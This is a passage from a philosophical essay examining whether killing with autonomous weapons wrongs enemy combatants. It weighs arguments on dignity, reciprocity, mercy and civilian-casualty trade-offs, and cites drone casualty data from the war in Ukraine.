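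McMahan and his followers reject the contract because they deny that soldiers on both sides are moral equals. In their view, unjust invaders wrong the defenders whether they use rifles or robots. The invaders lose their rights by taking part in the invasion, not by ceding them to anyone in particular. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes a tradition that judges killing by the moral status of the target. On this approach, even an agent whom nobody could hold responsible might be allowed to kill someone who is liable to attack. It would then be hard to explain why the killer must be able to hold a permission.

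Skerker and colleagues reply that no international authority can say which side is just, so a rule that permitted only the just side to fight would be unworkable. This is a good reason for the law to treat both sides alike, but it does not show that they are morally equal. They also say their main aim is to explain why people dislike the idea of killing by robot. Anyone who believes in the equality of combatants will feel this aversion, whether or not the belief is true. One of them, who has spent his career working with the US military, reports that service members overwhelmingly accept conventional enemies as equals. The contract may well explain how some soldiers feel, but unless combatants really are equals, it does not show that robots wrong people. Skerker and colleagues also do not say whether the wrong would outweigh the lives that robots might save.

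### Killing for no reason

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that machines follow rules, and moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules. The second is that machines cannot act for reasons, which would apply even to a machine that always reached the right answer. They argue that acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, and that a machine has none of these. So when a machine kills a lawful target, it does not do so because he is a lawful target, or for any other reason.

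They connect this with a long-standing concern about soldiers' motives. Augustine and other Christian writers on war wanted soldiers to fight with the right intention as well as obey the rules. A racist might enlist in a just war because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. Even if he follows every rule and kills only enemy soldiers, most people would be uneasy about sending him. A sociopath who obeys the rules but is not moved by any moral consideration is closer to a machine than the racist is. Purves and colleagues think that if we should hesitate to send an army of sociopaths, we should also hesitate to send one made up of machines.

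The obvious reply is that a machine cannot act for bad reasons either, so it cannot be the racist. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2015 article, admit that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would give us a reason to replace them with machines. Nobody knows how many soldiers kill from such motives, and the number probably varies a good deal between armies.

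Purves and colleagues can reply that the sociopath has no evil motive and still disturbs us. But he disturbs us partly because we wouldn't trust him in a situation the rules don't cover. It is hard to imagine him as perfectly reliable, and if we do, he seems much less objectionable. It is also unclear whether his lack of the right motive wrongs the people he kills. If a man pulls a stranger out of a river only for the reward, we may think less of him, but the stranger has no complaint. The racist's victims may have a complaint that the machine's victims don't, because he acts out of hatred for them.

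*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that machines get their goals from people, so they can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. If so, the motives that matter are those of the officer who sent the weapon. She may have excellent reasons to defend a town, but whether these are also reasons to kill the man the weapon kills again depends on whether she has decided to kill him.

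In their 2020 article, Skerker and colleagues instead require the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not a soldier uses it, because, they say, that capacity is necessary for having duties. This avoids the awkward question of soldiers' real motives. But the racist has the capacity too, so the contract allows him to kill an enemy soldier out of hatred. Yet an officer who sends a machine to kill the same soldier violates that soldier's rights, whereas the 2015 argument objected to both killings.

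Purves and colleagues thought that their objection always counts against using the machines, but that enough good could outweigh it. For example, they conceded that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, since only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill. But they thought it would still be a moral improvement because it would spare civilians. Almost everyone would agree, which suggests that killing for no reason is a fairly minor wrong compared with killing the wrong people.

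### Two kinds of reciprocity

Some writers who say that war must be reciprocal mean that enemies must recognise each other as bound by the same moral rules, while others mean that both must be in danger. *Deontology, consequentialism and reciprocity in contemporary just war thinking* contrasts soldiers' reasoning, which stresses reciprocity, with the duty-based reasoning of philosophers and lawyers, and notes that the tension between them becomes apparent when Western armies fight the forces of non-liberal states. But a soldier who follows the rules so that the enemy will follow them too is making a bargain, and two armies could agree to one that allowed robots.

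Brand (2023), in *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war*, argues from mutual recognition. He thinks the rules of war come from Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he says that such a duty must bind everyone, whatever their role. A civilian can demand that soldiers not target her, but she must also accept that a soldier could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. Brand says this requires "constitutive symmetry", meaning that both parties must be the same kind of being. Machines are not concerned with death as humans are, so a human and a machine can never exchange roles.

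Brand reads Asaro and Sparrow as objecting only to present machines, which would mean their objections might not apply to better ones. He intends his own argument to hold whatever the state of technology, and so to rule out every future machine as well.

The difficulty is that Brand has to treat the machine as one of the parties. If the parties are the officer and the soldier she attacks, they can exchange roles, because she only has to accept that he could send a machine against her. Brand therefore needs to show, as Sparrow tried to, that the machine takes the officer's place in the relationship. Otherwise, his appeal to symmetry would condemn autonomous weapons no more than rifles, since rifles don't fear death either.

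Brand also considers whether his view is too demanding, since machines might reduce casualties. He replies that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy rather than from soldiers who break the rules on their own initiative, so armies could reduce these deaths by changing their strategy. But an army could change its strategy and use the machines as well. If doing both saved more people, Brand would still have to explain why reciprocity matters more than those extra lives. He admits some sympathy for this objection.

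Other writers hold that killing in war is justified only if both sides face danger. In this view, soldiers may kill each other in self-defence because each threatens the other. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, describe the view as contentious but still widely held. This view leads to what Paul Kahn called the "paradox of riskless warfare". Armies try to protect their own soldiers, but an army that succeeds completely loses its justification for killing. Rebera and Wood think there are good grounds for rejecting Kahn's strong version of the claim.

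Several ordinary features of war count against this account. Rebera and Wood point out that soldiers may fire on a fleeing enemy who cannot shoot back, because he may regroup and attack later. In a 2010 paper, Strawser, who later co-wrote the argument about reasons, defended a principle of unnecessary risk, under which a commander should not expose her soldiers to lethal danger unless it helps to achieve a good that she could not achieve more safely. The Blog of the APA presents spears, guns, tanks and drones as successive ways of following this principle. A general who sent soldiers into a village on foot just to give the enemy a fair chance of killing them would be doing something terrible.

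Even if danger had to be mutual, this would not be an argument against autonomous weapons in particular. A Reaper drone pilot thousands of miles from the battlefield decides on each attack but faces no physical danger. An infantry officer who launches an autonomous weapon from a trench under fire may be in great danger. A requirement of mutual danger would forbid the pilot's attack and allow the officer's, which is almost the reverse of what Sparrow and Asaro want.

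A more plausible worry is that soldiers who are not in danger stop seeing their enemies as human beings. In 2013 Sparrow argued that remote pilots have little use for the traditional military virtues of courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. He doubted that a screen could convey enough of a target's humanity for the pilot to feel compassion. Rebera and Wood reply with a case from 2023, when Ukrainian drones were hunting a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, along his trench. He came out with his hands up and pleaded for his life. The drone pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and after a short discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. A drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. One pilot said that Anitin was an enemy who had killed his comrades, but added, "I still felt sorry for him".

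The surrender shows that a pilot can feel compassion for someone seen only through a camera. We can't infer from one case how often remote pilots do, and Ukrainian pilots often work close enough to the front to be in danger themselves. Rebera and Wood make a stronger claim: soldiers who are safe have more time to think, so we should expect them to make better decisions than soldiers under fire. If they are right, people who care about recognition should often welcome distance, as long as somebody is watching the screen.

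### The ability to hold fire

Leveringhaus bases his "argument from human agency" on what the pilots in Ukraine were able to do. Soldiers have often refused to fire at the enemy, even under orders, but once an autonomous weapon has picked a target, it will carry out its programming. If an army removes people from the point where the weapon strikes, no one can change their mind about killing.

Leveringhaus accepts that combatants have no right not to be killed by the enemy, but he argues that people can still have reason to change their minds about killing a lawful target, because rights are not all that matters. It is often better to spare someone whom one is permitted to kill, and pity or mercy can lead people to do so. This is especially important in war, because soldiers can become lawful targets just by joining an army.

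This argument does not require the officer to have any relationship with the dead man, so it avoids some of the problems with Sparrow's account. It also gives a reason to let a human operator override an autonomous weapon. Leveringhaus admits that an operator may have almost no time to do this. If so, he thinks these weapons and some established ones are more troubling than people assume. But even a pilot at 15,000 feet has to decide whether to release the bomb.

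A machine could also be programmed to hold fire, for instance whenever a man drops his rifle, but a programmer has to think of each case in advance, as with a rule to spare sleeping soldiers. A soldier may lower his rifle for a reason nobody would have put on a list, such as seeing an enemy soldier laugh at a letter from home. The machine would shoot the enemy soldier unless a rule happened to apply.

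The freedom that lets soldiers refuse to kill also lets them kill people whom nobody told them to kill. Leveringhaus discusses Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission, went on a shooting rampage and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians. Leveringhaus uses the case to show that a state can pay compensation for crimes it did not order, but it is also an example of this freedom. An army that replaced soldiers with reliable machines would lose some acts of mercy and prevent some atrocities. It is doubtful that mercy always matters more than preventing atrocities.

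Leveringhaus largely accepts this. He does not claim that we owe it to combatants to spare them, so his argument allows trade-offs. If autonomous weapons saved many lives, that could justify the loss of human agency. He therefore does not argue that the weapons are always wrong, but asks their defenders to show that the gain is large enough. He also gives up the central claim of the relational view, that the machine wrongs the soldier it kills, because on his account the soldier loses a chance of mercy to which he had no right.

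### Things that feel nothing

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks critics should be more precise than the common objection that machines cannot value human life. He imagines a machine whose highest goal is to protect people. It would accept its own destruction to avoid killing anyone, and would kill only if it had no other way to save a life. In a sense it values life more than an exhausted soldier does. Haiden thinks that critics such as Heyns would probably still object to it, and that the best explanation for their objection is that the machine feels nothing. He restates their objection as one to violence by non-conscious things against conscious beings.

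He connects this with the source of human dignity. Drawing on the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, he says we owe people respect because they are conscious. A waiter has his own experience, in which the customer is a minor character, though the customer may be tempted to treat him as part of the background. A machine can be designed to take great care of the waiter, but it cannot appreciate that he has a point of view.

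Haiden then asks why a conscious victim needs a conscious killer, and finds most of the usual answers unconvincing. Some critics say nobody can plead with a machine. Haiden replies that surrendering to a well-designed one might be safer than surrendering to a human, who may abuse prisoners. Others fear that officers who can kill at the press of a button will start to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden calls this speculative, and suggests that armies could guard against it by counting and evaluating deaths and by making officers justify each use of the weapon.

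Haiden takes more seriously the idea that sending such a machine signals disrespect. Suppose a newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation of music to a piano recital. She works hard and means well, but Haiden thinks the newspaper has wronged the pianist. But he adds that the pianist might be pleased if she is well known and her review would help his career. Sending her can therefore express different things, depending on which aspect of it people focus on.

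The comparison works because a review is supposed to judge the music. If the concert hall sent an engineer with no ear for music to measure the noise level, the pianist would have no reason to feel insulted. Defenders of autonomous weapons can say that an attack is more like the engineer's visit, since an army attacks soldiers to stop them from fighting, not to assess their lives. Haiden's comparison therefore works only if killing ought to include some appreciation of the victim, which is what the relational view needs to prove. A critic of these weapons could reply that ending a life calls for appreciation of that life much more obviously than measuring noise calls for an ear for music, but this is an intuition that people who already accept autonomous weapons are unlikely to share.

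Haiden concludes that nobody has shown that violence by non-conscious things necessarily violates dignity. He thinks people have to settle which acts express respect for conscious beings before they argue about the weapons.

### If a machine could understand

Suppose engineers build a better machine, one that behaves exactly like a wise and decent soldier but feels nothing. Skerker and colleagues consider a machine much like this and reject it because they think it would only act as if it understood the value of life, so nobody could cede rights to it. Purves and colleagues would probably say that it still acts for no reasons, and it would still be one of Haiden's non-conscious killers. Leveringhaus's argument is more favourable to it. If it could refuse an order in a situation nobody had foreseen, it would have the ability he says machines lack, even though it would not refuse out of pity.

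Consciousness without moral understanding would not be enough. A dog is conscious, but it does not know what a life is worth to a human being, and Skerker and colleagues would not allow an army of dogs to kill soldiers. Haiden's description of the problem would not apply to such an army, yet being killed by dogs hardly seems more dignified than being killed by drones.

Suppose a machine were conscious, cared about its own survival and understood that other beings care about theirs. Skerker and colleagues find this very hard to imagine, but their argument requires the killer to be a moral equal, not necessarily a human. Such a machine could hold a permission to kill, act for good reasons and show mercy. It could also act out of hatred, so it would lose the one advantage machines had in the argument about motives.

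Brand is the exception, since he says machines will always lack the human concern with mortality. But this is a prediction about machines, and it does not follow from Korsgaard's idea of reversing roles. If a machine had only one body and no backup copy, and dreaded losing that body, it is not obvious why the machine could not exchange roles with a soldier. Brand could insist that no machine will ever be like this, but then his argument would still depend on the future of technology.

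An army would struggle to show that it had built such a machine. A language model can already write movingly about the fear of death, but it learned to do this from people who feared death, so its writing is poor evidence that it is afraid. The army would also lose much of what it wanted from autonomous weapons. Commanders want a weapon that will not refuse orders and that they can send where they would not risk a soldier. A machine that understood killing might refuse, and if it valued its own life, commanders would have to justify risking that life too.

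## The opposing view: what matters is who dies and how

Opponents of the relational view think it makes no difference to a dead soldier whether his killer could feel pity, hold a permission or understand death. Suppose a Hellfire missile instantly kills a fighter who is carrying mortar shells up an empty hillside. A helicopter pilot may have fired it after watching him for ten minutes, or an operator in Nevada may have fired it from a drone after watching him for just as long. Or a program on an uncrewed aircraft may have classified him as a fighter and fired while the officer who launched the aircraft was asleep. In all three cases, the same man dies in the same way at the same time.

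In every version of the case, the man was liable to be killed, because he was bringing shells to a mortar crew, and he died in the same way. Only who decided to kill him changes, and opponents hold that this cannot wrong him. If he had been a farmer carrying firewood, or if the missile had burned him slowly, his family would have a complaint, but they would have it against the pilot as much as against the officer who sent the program.

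Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, rejects a two-step argument: killing someone with an autonomous weapon is always disrespectful, and it is wrong to kill people disrespectfully. He thinks the first step assumes what critics need to prove. He quotes Horowitz, who asked why an instantly fatal shot from a machine should be worse than being bludgeoned, set on fire or hit by a cruise missile. To answer, critics have to name something human killers have and machines lack, and show that it makes killing respectful.

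Lim considers whether emotion matters, since a soldier who has lost friends may understand what it means to take a life. He replies that soldiers in battle rarely have time for such thoughts, and that a man who shoots to save himself sees his enemy as little more than an obstacle. Feelings can also distort what soldiers see. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom Lim quotes, suggests this may be why an American helicopter gunner in Iraq in 2007 took a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people.

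The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that victims are indifferent to whether their killer can comprehend the value of a life. Lim is on the same side but does not accept this argument. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives happily without knowing that his whole life is a television programme, and Lim thinks the producers still humiliate him. So there may be a difference between the three versions even though the man on the hillside notices none.

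Opponents also have to explain cases where the decision does seem to matter. Suppose the air force had auctioned the right to fire the missile, and a dentist on holiday had bought it. The fighter would still have been liable to be killed and would still have died instantly, but most people would think the auction wronged him. Opponents can reply that the auction turned his death into entertainment and the program does not. This seems right, but they can then no longer claim that only liability and the manner of death matter. They have to accept that making the decision in a contemptible way can wrong someone, and argue that nobody has shown the program decides in such a way.

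### Whether there is a right to a dignified death

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre called the complaint about dignity "almost bizarre". He wrote that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives combatants "the right to die a dignified death in war". Attackers often break no rule when sailors drown in locked compartments or infantrymen suffocate in collapsed bunkers. The article of the Geneva Conventions that forbids "outrages upon personal dignity" protects people who are taking no active part in the fighting, such as prisoners. Until combatants surrender or are too badly hurt to fight, the law protects them from certain weapons and needless suffering, but it does not guarantee them a dignified death.

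In an essay on respect for persons for The Strategy Bridge, an online strategy journal, the retired US Army colonel C. Anthony Pfaff quotes Scharre and replies that Scharre misses the point. Pfaff says critics object to how the decision to kill is made, and are not claiming that death by robot is more horrible. A human judge can imagine being in the defendant's place and ask whether she would have done the same, which may give her a reason for leniency that nobody had listed beforehand. Pfaff thinks a machine might learn to detect many relevant factors and still count only reasons to harm someone, never reasons not to.

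Pfaff is right about what philosophers such as Asaro and Sparrow mean, though the reply leaves campaigners unable to rely on some of their most effective images. If soldiers are more terrified of a machine that hunts them than of a piloted drone, the terror is part of how they die. Opponents of the relational view can weigh that terror as a harm and ask engineers to reduce it, so the relational view has to hold even when nobody fears the machine.

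Pfaff defends the complaint against Scharre but ends up closer to Scharre's side. He observes that an Islamic State fighter would not know whether a human or a machine had sent the bomb that hit him, so the difference does not seem to matter much. For civilians, he uses the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that if a rule sometimes works to a person's advantage and never to his disadvantage, people who follow it can be said to act for his sake. Pfaff argues that if autonomous weapons are more precise than soldiers and never kill from rage or fatigue, they put nobody at greater risk. Using them would then show respect for the people they might hit, even if it broke the relationship Sparrow describes.

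This works for a farmer near the hillside, but not obviously for the fighter. Better aim puts the fighter at greater risk, because the missile is less likely to miss. He gains something if the machine would accept his surrender when an angry soldier would not. Whether he gains overall depends on how often each happens, so the army cannot say in advance that its rule never works to his disadvantage. Following Applbaum's principle is therefore mainly a way to respect bystanders, whereas the relational view is mainly about the targets.

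### A wrong that nobody could detect

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker predicts in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) that armies will generally prefer weapons that can switch between modes. A drone might take orders from a remote operator in one attack and choose its own target in the next. Only whoever set the mode would know whether the operator or the drone had chosen the target, so everyone else, including the dead man's family, could say only that the attack might have violated his dignity.

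Baker accepts that a wrong can go unnoticed, since a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody catches him. But he thinks it would be awkward to regulate something as crude as war based on violations that are usually invisible. In his view, the laws of war focus almost entirely on reducing physical harm, and states are more likely to obey rules that reflect how wars are actually fought.

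But the laws of war already depend on facts that nobody can see on the ground. If a shell kills a family, the crater may not show whether the gunner aimed at them, which would be a war crime, or at a tank behind their house, which might be lawful. Investigators look for orders, radio messages and witnesses. The position of a switch should be easier to establish than a gunner's intention, as long as the army keeps honest records and lets outsiders read them. Armies often won't, so Baker's point is a serious objection to a treaty, because rival governments would want to check that others were complying, but a weak objection to the claim that the man was wronged.

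This point is a bigger problem for Sparrow's fallback argument, that sending a robot is disrespectful because of what people take it to express. If nobody can tell that a robot made the decision, it is unclear how the killing can express anything that a remote pilot's would not. Sparrow could say that an army expresses contempt by adopting the policy, whether or not a robot made the decision that day. But then a man whom a human operator chose to kill with the same drone would seem to suffer the same insult. Sparrow could also say that an act expresses whatever people would see in it if they knew the facts. This is more plausible, and it fits the charitable reading of Nagel.

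Baker also doubts that dignity is a solid enough idea for international law. Citing the philosopher Remy Debes, he notes that people rarely used the word for a worth that all humans share until well into the twentieth century. He adds that China's written submissions to the United Nations experts repeated nearly every common objection to autonomous weapons except this one. The history is more a problem for the word than for the idea, since by Debes's account the abolitionists hardly used "dignity" in this sense, yet they knew what was wrong with slavery. China's omission matters more, because a ban needs the agreement of governments that may not share Western philosophers' moral assumptions.

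### The exchange between Jenkins and Purves and Sparrow

In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) take Sparrow to be claiming that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, either fail to convey respect for enemy combatants or convey disrespect. They call this difference "illusory". Sparrow himself grants that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill. If she can still respect the people it kills, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon should be able to as well. If the officer who fires the missile can't, the missile is as objectionable as the autonomous weapon.

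Brand reports Jenkins and Purves's argument that a ban based on respect would also have to cover cruise missiles and long-range artillery, and that armies left with only close-combat weapons would kill far more people. He answers with a Canadian-led study for the United Nations, which he takes to show that wars have become less deadly because the fighting is on a smaller scale and medical care has improved, not mainly because of long-range artillery. He adds that governments could ban autonomous weapons even if other weapons also break the moral law. That is true, and a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it. But neither point shows that autonomous weapons are any worse than older ones, which Jenkins and Purves deny.

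Jenkins and Purves's objection is most effective against the claim that the relationship is missing. It is less effective against the claim that sending a robot expresses contempt, because people may see contempt in the use of a robot but not in the use of a cruise missile, and on Sparrow's account that would be a real difference. To rule out that difference, Jenkins and Purves also have to claim, as they do, that public attitudes cannot settle the matter unless sound moral reasons support them.

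Jenkins and Purves also argue that using autonomous weapons can show respect. Suppose an army could permissibly send ordinary soldiers, but expects to kill fewer civilians if it sends autonomous weapons instead. They think sending the weapons would be consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. It also seems to meet Nagel's standard as Sparrow interprets it, on which an attacker acknowledges bystanders' humanity by weighing their deaths. An officer who chooses a weapon because she expects it to kill fewer civilians has let their lives guide her choice, and she could tell them so.

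However, the officer cannot show respect to one person by respecting another. A doctor who lies to one patient to get to the next sooner may help the second, but she has still lied to the first. Sparrow can therefore agree that the officer respects the villagers and still insist that she treats the fighters with contempt. Jenkins and Purves would reply that he has not identified any contempt that a missile strike lacks. So their point about civilians answers him only if they are right that attacking with an autonomous weapon is just as respectful as attacking with a missile.

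Sparrow had doubted that a machine could understand morality. Jenkins and Purves think such doubts no longer matter, because the Go program AlphaGo and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson beat the best human players whether or not they understood what they were doing. But anyone can tell that AlphaGo plays well, because the rules of Go determine who wins. People who disagree about whether ten civilian deaths were too many for the capture of a bridge have no such rules to consult, so they will also disagree about how well the machine is performing.

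Jenkins and Purves also count the effects on the people who would otherwise have to kill. They cite Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser's argument that societies exploit soldiers by shifting moral responsibility onto them when they are vulnerable. Machines might relieve soldiers of this burden. The Blog of the APA similarly argues that autonomous weapons would reduce psychological harm, because fewer people would have to make life-and-death decisions. It concludes that states would be obliged to use the weapons once they obeyed the laws of war as well as human-operated weapons do on average. On this account, who decides matters because of the effect on the person deciding. A defender of the relational view may feel that killing ought to trouble somebody, but an army would then have to ask operators as young as twenty to bear that distress for the sake of enemies who will never know about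 it.

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He first rejects the common explanation that such weapons cannot be used within the rules of distinction and proportionality. An army can use antipersonnel mines within both rules, for example, by laying them in a marked area around a base and fencing civilians out. And if breaking those rules were all that made a weapon evil, the category would be redundant, because the rules already forbid the attacks. He finds more persuasive the explanation that evil weapons cause disproportionate suffering, but he thinks it fails too, given how much suffering permitted weapons cause.

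Sparrow takes this to show that the evil must lie elsewhere, and his original article located it in what using the weapon expresses. An opponent could accept all his criticisms and conclude that there is no category of inherently evil weapons, only a list of weapons that governments found repellent or did not need. To resist this conclusion, Sparrow has to rely on people's conviction that some weapons, such as poison gas, are wrong for reasons beyond the number of their victims. The surveys show little sign that people hold such a conviction about defensive autonomous weapons.

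Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. In a note to the rejoinder, Sparrow writes that only the most hardline of them think there are things we should not do however many lives are at stake. But someone who would use any weapon whenever it did some good does not, he says, really believe that some weapons are evil in themselves. His more careful claim is that using such a weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". This brings him close to Nagel's view of extreme cases. In such a case, Sparrow and his critics might therefore give an officer the same advice, though he would expect her to regret having followed it.

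This need not undermine his case for a treaty. Nagel replied to Brandt that each government would rate its own stakes as high as it liked. This supports a treaty without exceptions, even if an exception would occasionally be right. But the reply is about how governments behave, so it would hold even if the weapons did not wrong any soldier.

Jenkins and Purves did not dismiss the public's unease as baseless. In 2020, they and Skerker acknowledged that critics had struggled to explain why being killed by a machine should be much different morally from being killed by a human combatant, and they offered the martial contract as a better explanation than Sparrow's.

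### A machine that acts as a responsible soldier would

The philosopher Leonard Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, proposes a standard of respect that a machine could meet. In a just war, an attack respects people's basic dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. A machine that does all this acts as a responsible combatant would, and it does not need to understand or feel anything to do so.

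Sparrow had already objected that the idea of a machine behaving ethically without being a full moral agent makes sense only to a behaviourist, someone who thinks outward conduct is all there is to judge. But Kahn claims that people under attack are owed certain treatment and that a machine could provide it. This doesn't require the machine to be ethical, just as a cash machine doesn't have to be honest to give customers the money they are owed. Someone who thinks people under attack are also owed a person's attention will see Kahn's claim as leaving out the point at issue.

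Kahn's four requirements mostly protect non-combatants. They protect the enemy soldier only by requiring that the attack on him be necessary. An army could apparently satisfy them by gassing an isolated garrison if no other weapon would work. The comparison with a responsible combatant is stricter, because a responsible soldier would refuse to use gas and might sometimes let a harmless sentry live. A machine that reproduced these choices would preserve something like the mercy Leveringhaus feared losing. But engineers would have to know what a responsible soldier would do in each case, and responsible soldiers disagree about when to spare an enemy.

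Kahn accepts for the sake of argument that sending such a machine may express contempt. He gives the example of a university that sends an autonomous robot to exterminate rats in a derelict building. Nobody objects to that, so sending one to kill people seems to treat them like rats. But he thinks the insult is less serious than it seems. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture, rape and enslavement, damage people's most fundamental abilities to direct their own lives. An army that passes up a chance to protect non-combatants probably violates their basic dignity too, since some of them will die or be injured. Contempt for combatants probably violates only non-basic dignity, because the attitude itself does not take away any of their abilities.

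He then proposes the Priority Hypothesis, that preventing a violation of basic dignity takes priority over avoiding a violation of non-basic dignity. So an officer who must choose between machines and soldiers who would attack civilians should send the machines. Kahn thinks she is required to send the machines even if her soldiers are disciplined and unlikely to attack civilians, as long as the machines are more accurate still and nothing else counts against sending them. He concludes that respect for dignity favours more research into these weapons, although in July 2022 he thought there were few settings, if any, in which they would consistently outperform well-trained soldiers.

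By his own account, he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically". It gives a sensible answer when the insult is mild and the danger to civilians is great, but it is less convincing as a general rule. Insulting a man who is about to be killed doesn't take away any ability he would otherwise keep. If every such insult is therefore non-basic, the ranking would allow an army to degrade any number of dying enemies to avoid one additional civilian death.

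### Five civilians or twelve

Suppose forty fighters hold a village where 600 civilians live. An army can attack with remotely piloted drones, whose operators approve every shot, or with autonomous ones. All forty fighters will die just as quickly either way, and the attackers are in no danger. The army expects the operators to kill twelve civilians and the autonomous drones to kill five.

Opponents of the relational view would send the autonomous drones, and they need not be utilitarians to do so. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that it can be permissible for robots to kill even if total welfare does not decide what is right in war. According to Lim, they compare the weapons with other technologies, whose risks people accept below a tolerable level. In the village, nobody knows beforehand who will die, but each civilian's risk is 2 per cent with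 the operators and about 0.8 per cent with the machines. The officer can therefore justify her choice to each of the 600 separately, without telling anyone that they must die for the greater good.

If this is their view, opponents also have to send the machines when doing so would save only one civilian. If both kinds of drone would kill five, opponents have no reason to pay for operators. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* endorses Arkin's standard of the average human soldier. If the operators are average, a machine that killed eleven civilians would meet that standard.

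They also have to accept that the five people killed by a machine may not be among the twelve whom operators would have killed. A machine may shoot a girl who any operator would have seen was holding a broom, while sparing people whom a nervous operator would have killed. Sparrow's article ends with the worry that a merely statistical ability to tell people apart may not satisfy what we owe non-combatants. The girl's parents could say that a human would have looked at her properly. But if the army had used operators, the parents of other children could have said that a machine would have made fewer mistakes. It is hard to see why the first complaint should count for more, unless a civilian is owed a human decision even when that puts her in greater danger.

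Someone who agrees with Asaro has to accept seven more civilian deaths so that a human can decide to kill forty men who will die anyway. This is uncomfortable under Nagel's own test, because an officer would have to tell a mother that the army could probably have spared her daughter, but only by letting a machine choose which fighters to shoot. An absolutist can answer that we sometimes have to let people die because saving them would require wronging somebody, as when we refuse to torture a prisoner's child. This answer is sound if letting a machine choose wrongs the fighters in a similar way. But a tortured child suffers terribly, while the fighters die in either case and the machine's choice deprives them only of someone's consideration.

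Most of the philosophers who object to autonomous weapons without being absolutists have to say how many civilian lives would outweigh the wrongs done to the fighters. If the wrongs to the forty fighters simply add up, and saving seven civilians doesn't outweigh them, then each wrong is more than about a sixth as bad as a civilian's death. If saving one civilian is enough, each is at most a fortieth as bad. People may reasonably refuse to make this calculation, but an officer who has to choose a drone will answer it by choosing. Brand worries about a cut in casualties of just 10 per cent, which here is roughly one civilian. Kahn's priority rule would require using the machines to save that one civilian even if there were 4,000 fighters. Sparrow's claim about tragedy allows the machines if they save enough lives, but he doesn't say how many that is.

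Everyone in this argument can also ask whether the army has to attack. Sparrow stresses that soldiers can always hold their fire. Suppose capturing the village is important enough to justify eight civilian deaths but not the twelve that human operators would cause. An army with only human operators has to stay out, and nobody dies in the attack. An army with autonomous drones may go in, and it kills five civilians and forty fighters. The more accurate weapon therefore leads to more deaths, unless the fighters would have killed as many people if left alone. Jenkins and Purves avoid this problem by comparing the weapons only where sending soldiers would already be permissible. The rule of proportionality contains no such condition, so an army that owned the drones could lawfully attack.

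## Whether modern war ever contained such recognition

Anyone who would accept more civilian deaths to keep humans deciding whom to kill must think that human killers already give their enemies something a machine would not. Critics of the relational view reply that they mostly don't. In most of modern war, killers and the people they killed have rarely seen each other. Gunners fire at map references, bomber crews attack cities, and engineers lay mines and leave. If these killers still recognise those they kill, in the sense of acknowledging them as people whose features and claims bear on whether they may be killed, then recognition requires so little that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon can give it too. If they don't, armies have been failing their enemies in this way for over a century, and autonomous weapons would change very little.

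### How people die in war

The official British medical history of the First World War sorts about 212,000 wounds by cause. Shells and mortar bombs caused about 59 per cent and bullets 39 per cent. Bayonets, which a soldier can hardly use without seeing his enemy, caused about one wound in 300. Bombers later killed many civilians from a distance. American aircraft killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945. They flew low enough for some of the crews to smell burning flesh, but no airman chose any of the victims individually.

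In Ukraine, drones have replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties. They caused less than 10 per cent of losses in 2022 and about 80 per cent in 2025, according to French Institute of International Relations figures cited in The Public's *Drones have become the main force in the war in Ukraine*. In January 2026 a Latvian intelligence service estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 per cent of deaths and injuries on both sides (AzVision, *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*, 2026). The commander of Ukraine's drone forces claimed that they had killed or wounded 156,735 Russian soldiers between December 2025 and April 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent. In June the defence minister put the figure since January at about 167,000 (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets*, 2026). These two counts overlap, and both come from Ukrainian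 officials.

These figures support the critics less than the older ones do. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a front where the skies are dominated by first-person-view drones, small aircraft loaded with explosives that a pilot steers by live video. The pilot usually sees the man he is about to kill, often until the picture cuts out. Some drones fly long distances to fixed coordinates with nobody watching, so the share of casualties caused by drones is not the same as the share of people who died in view of their killer. But the share who died in view of their killer must be much higher than it was in 2022, when artillery caused most of the deaths. Drone pilots can now see their victims better than most gunners ever could, although the victims still can't see them.

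### Missiles, mines and patterns of behaviour

Three kinds of attack are especially hard to reconcile with the relational view because people widely accept them, or did until recently, even though the killer knows very little about those killed.

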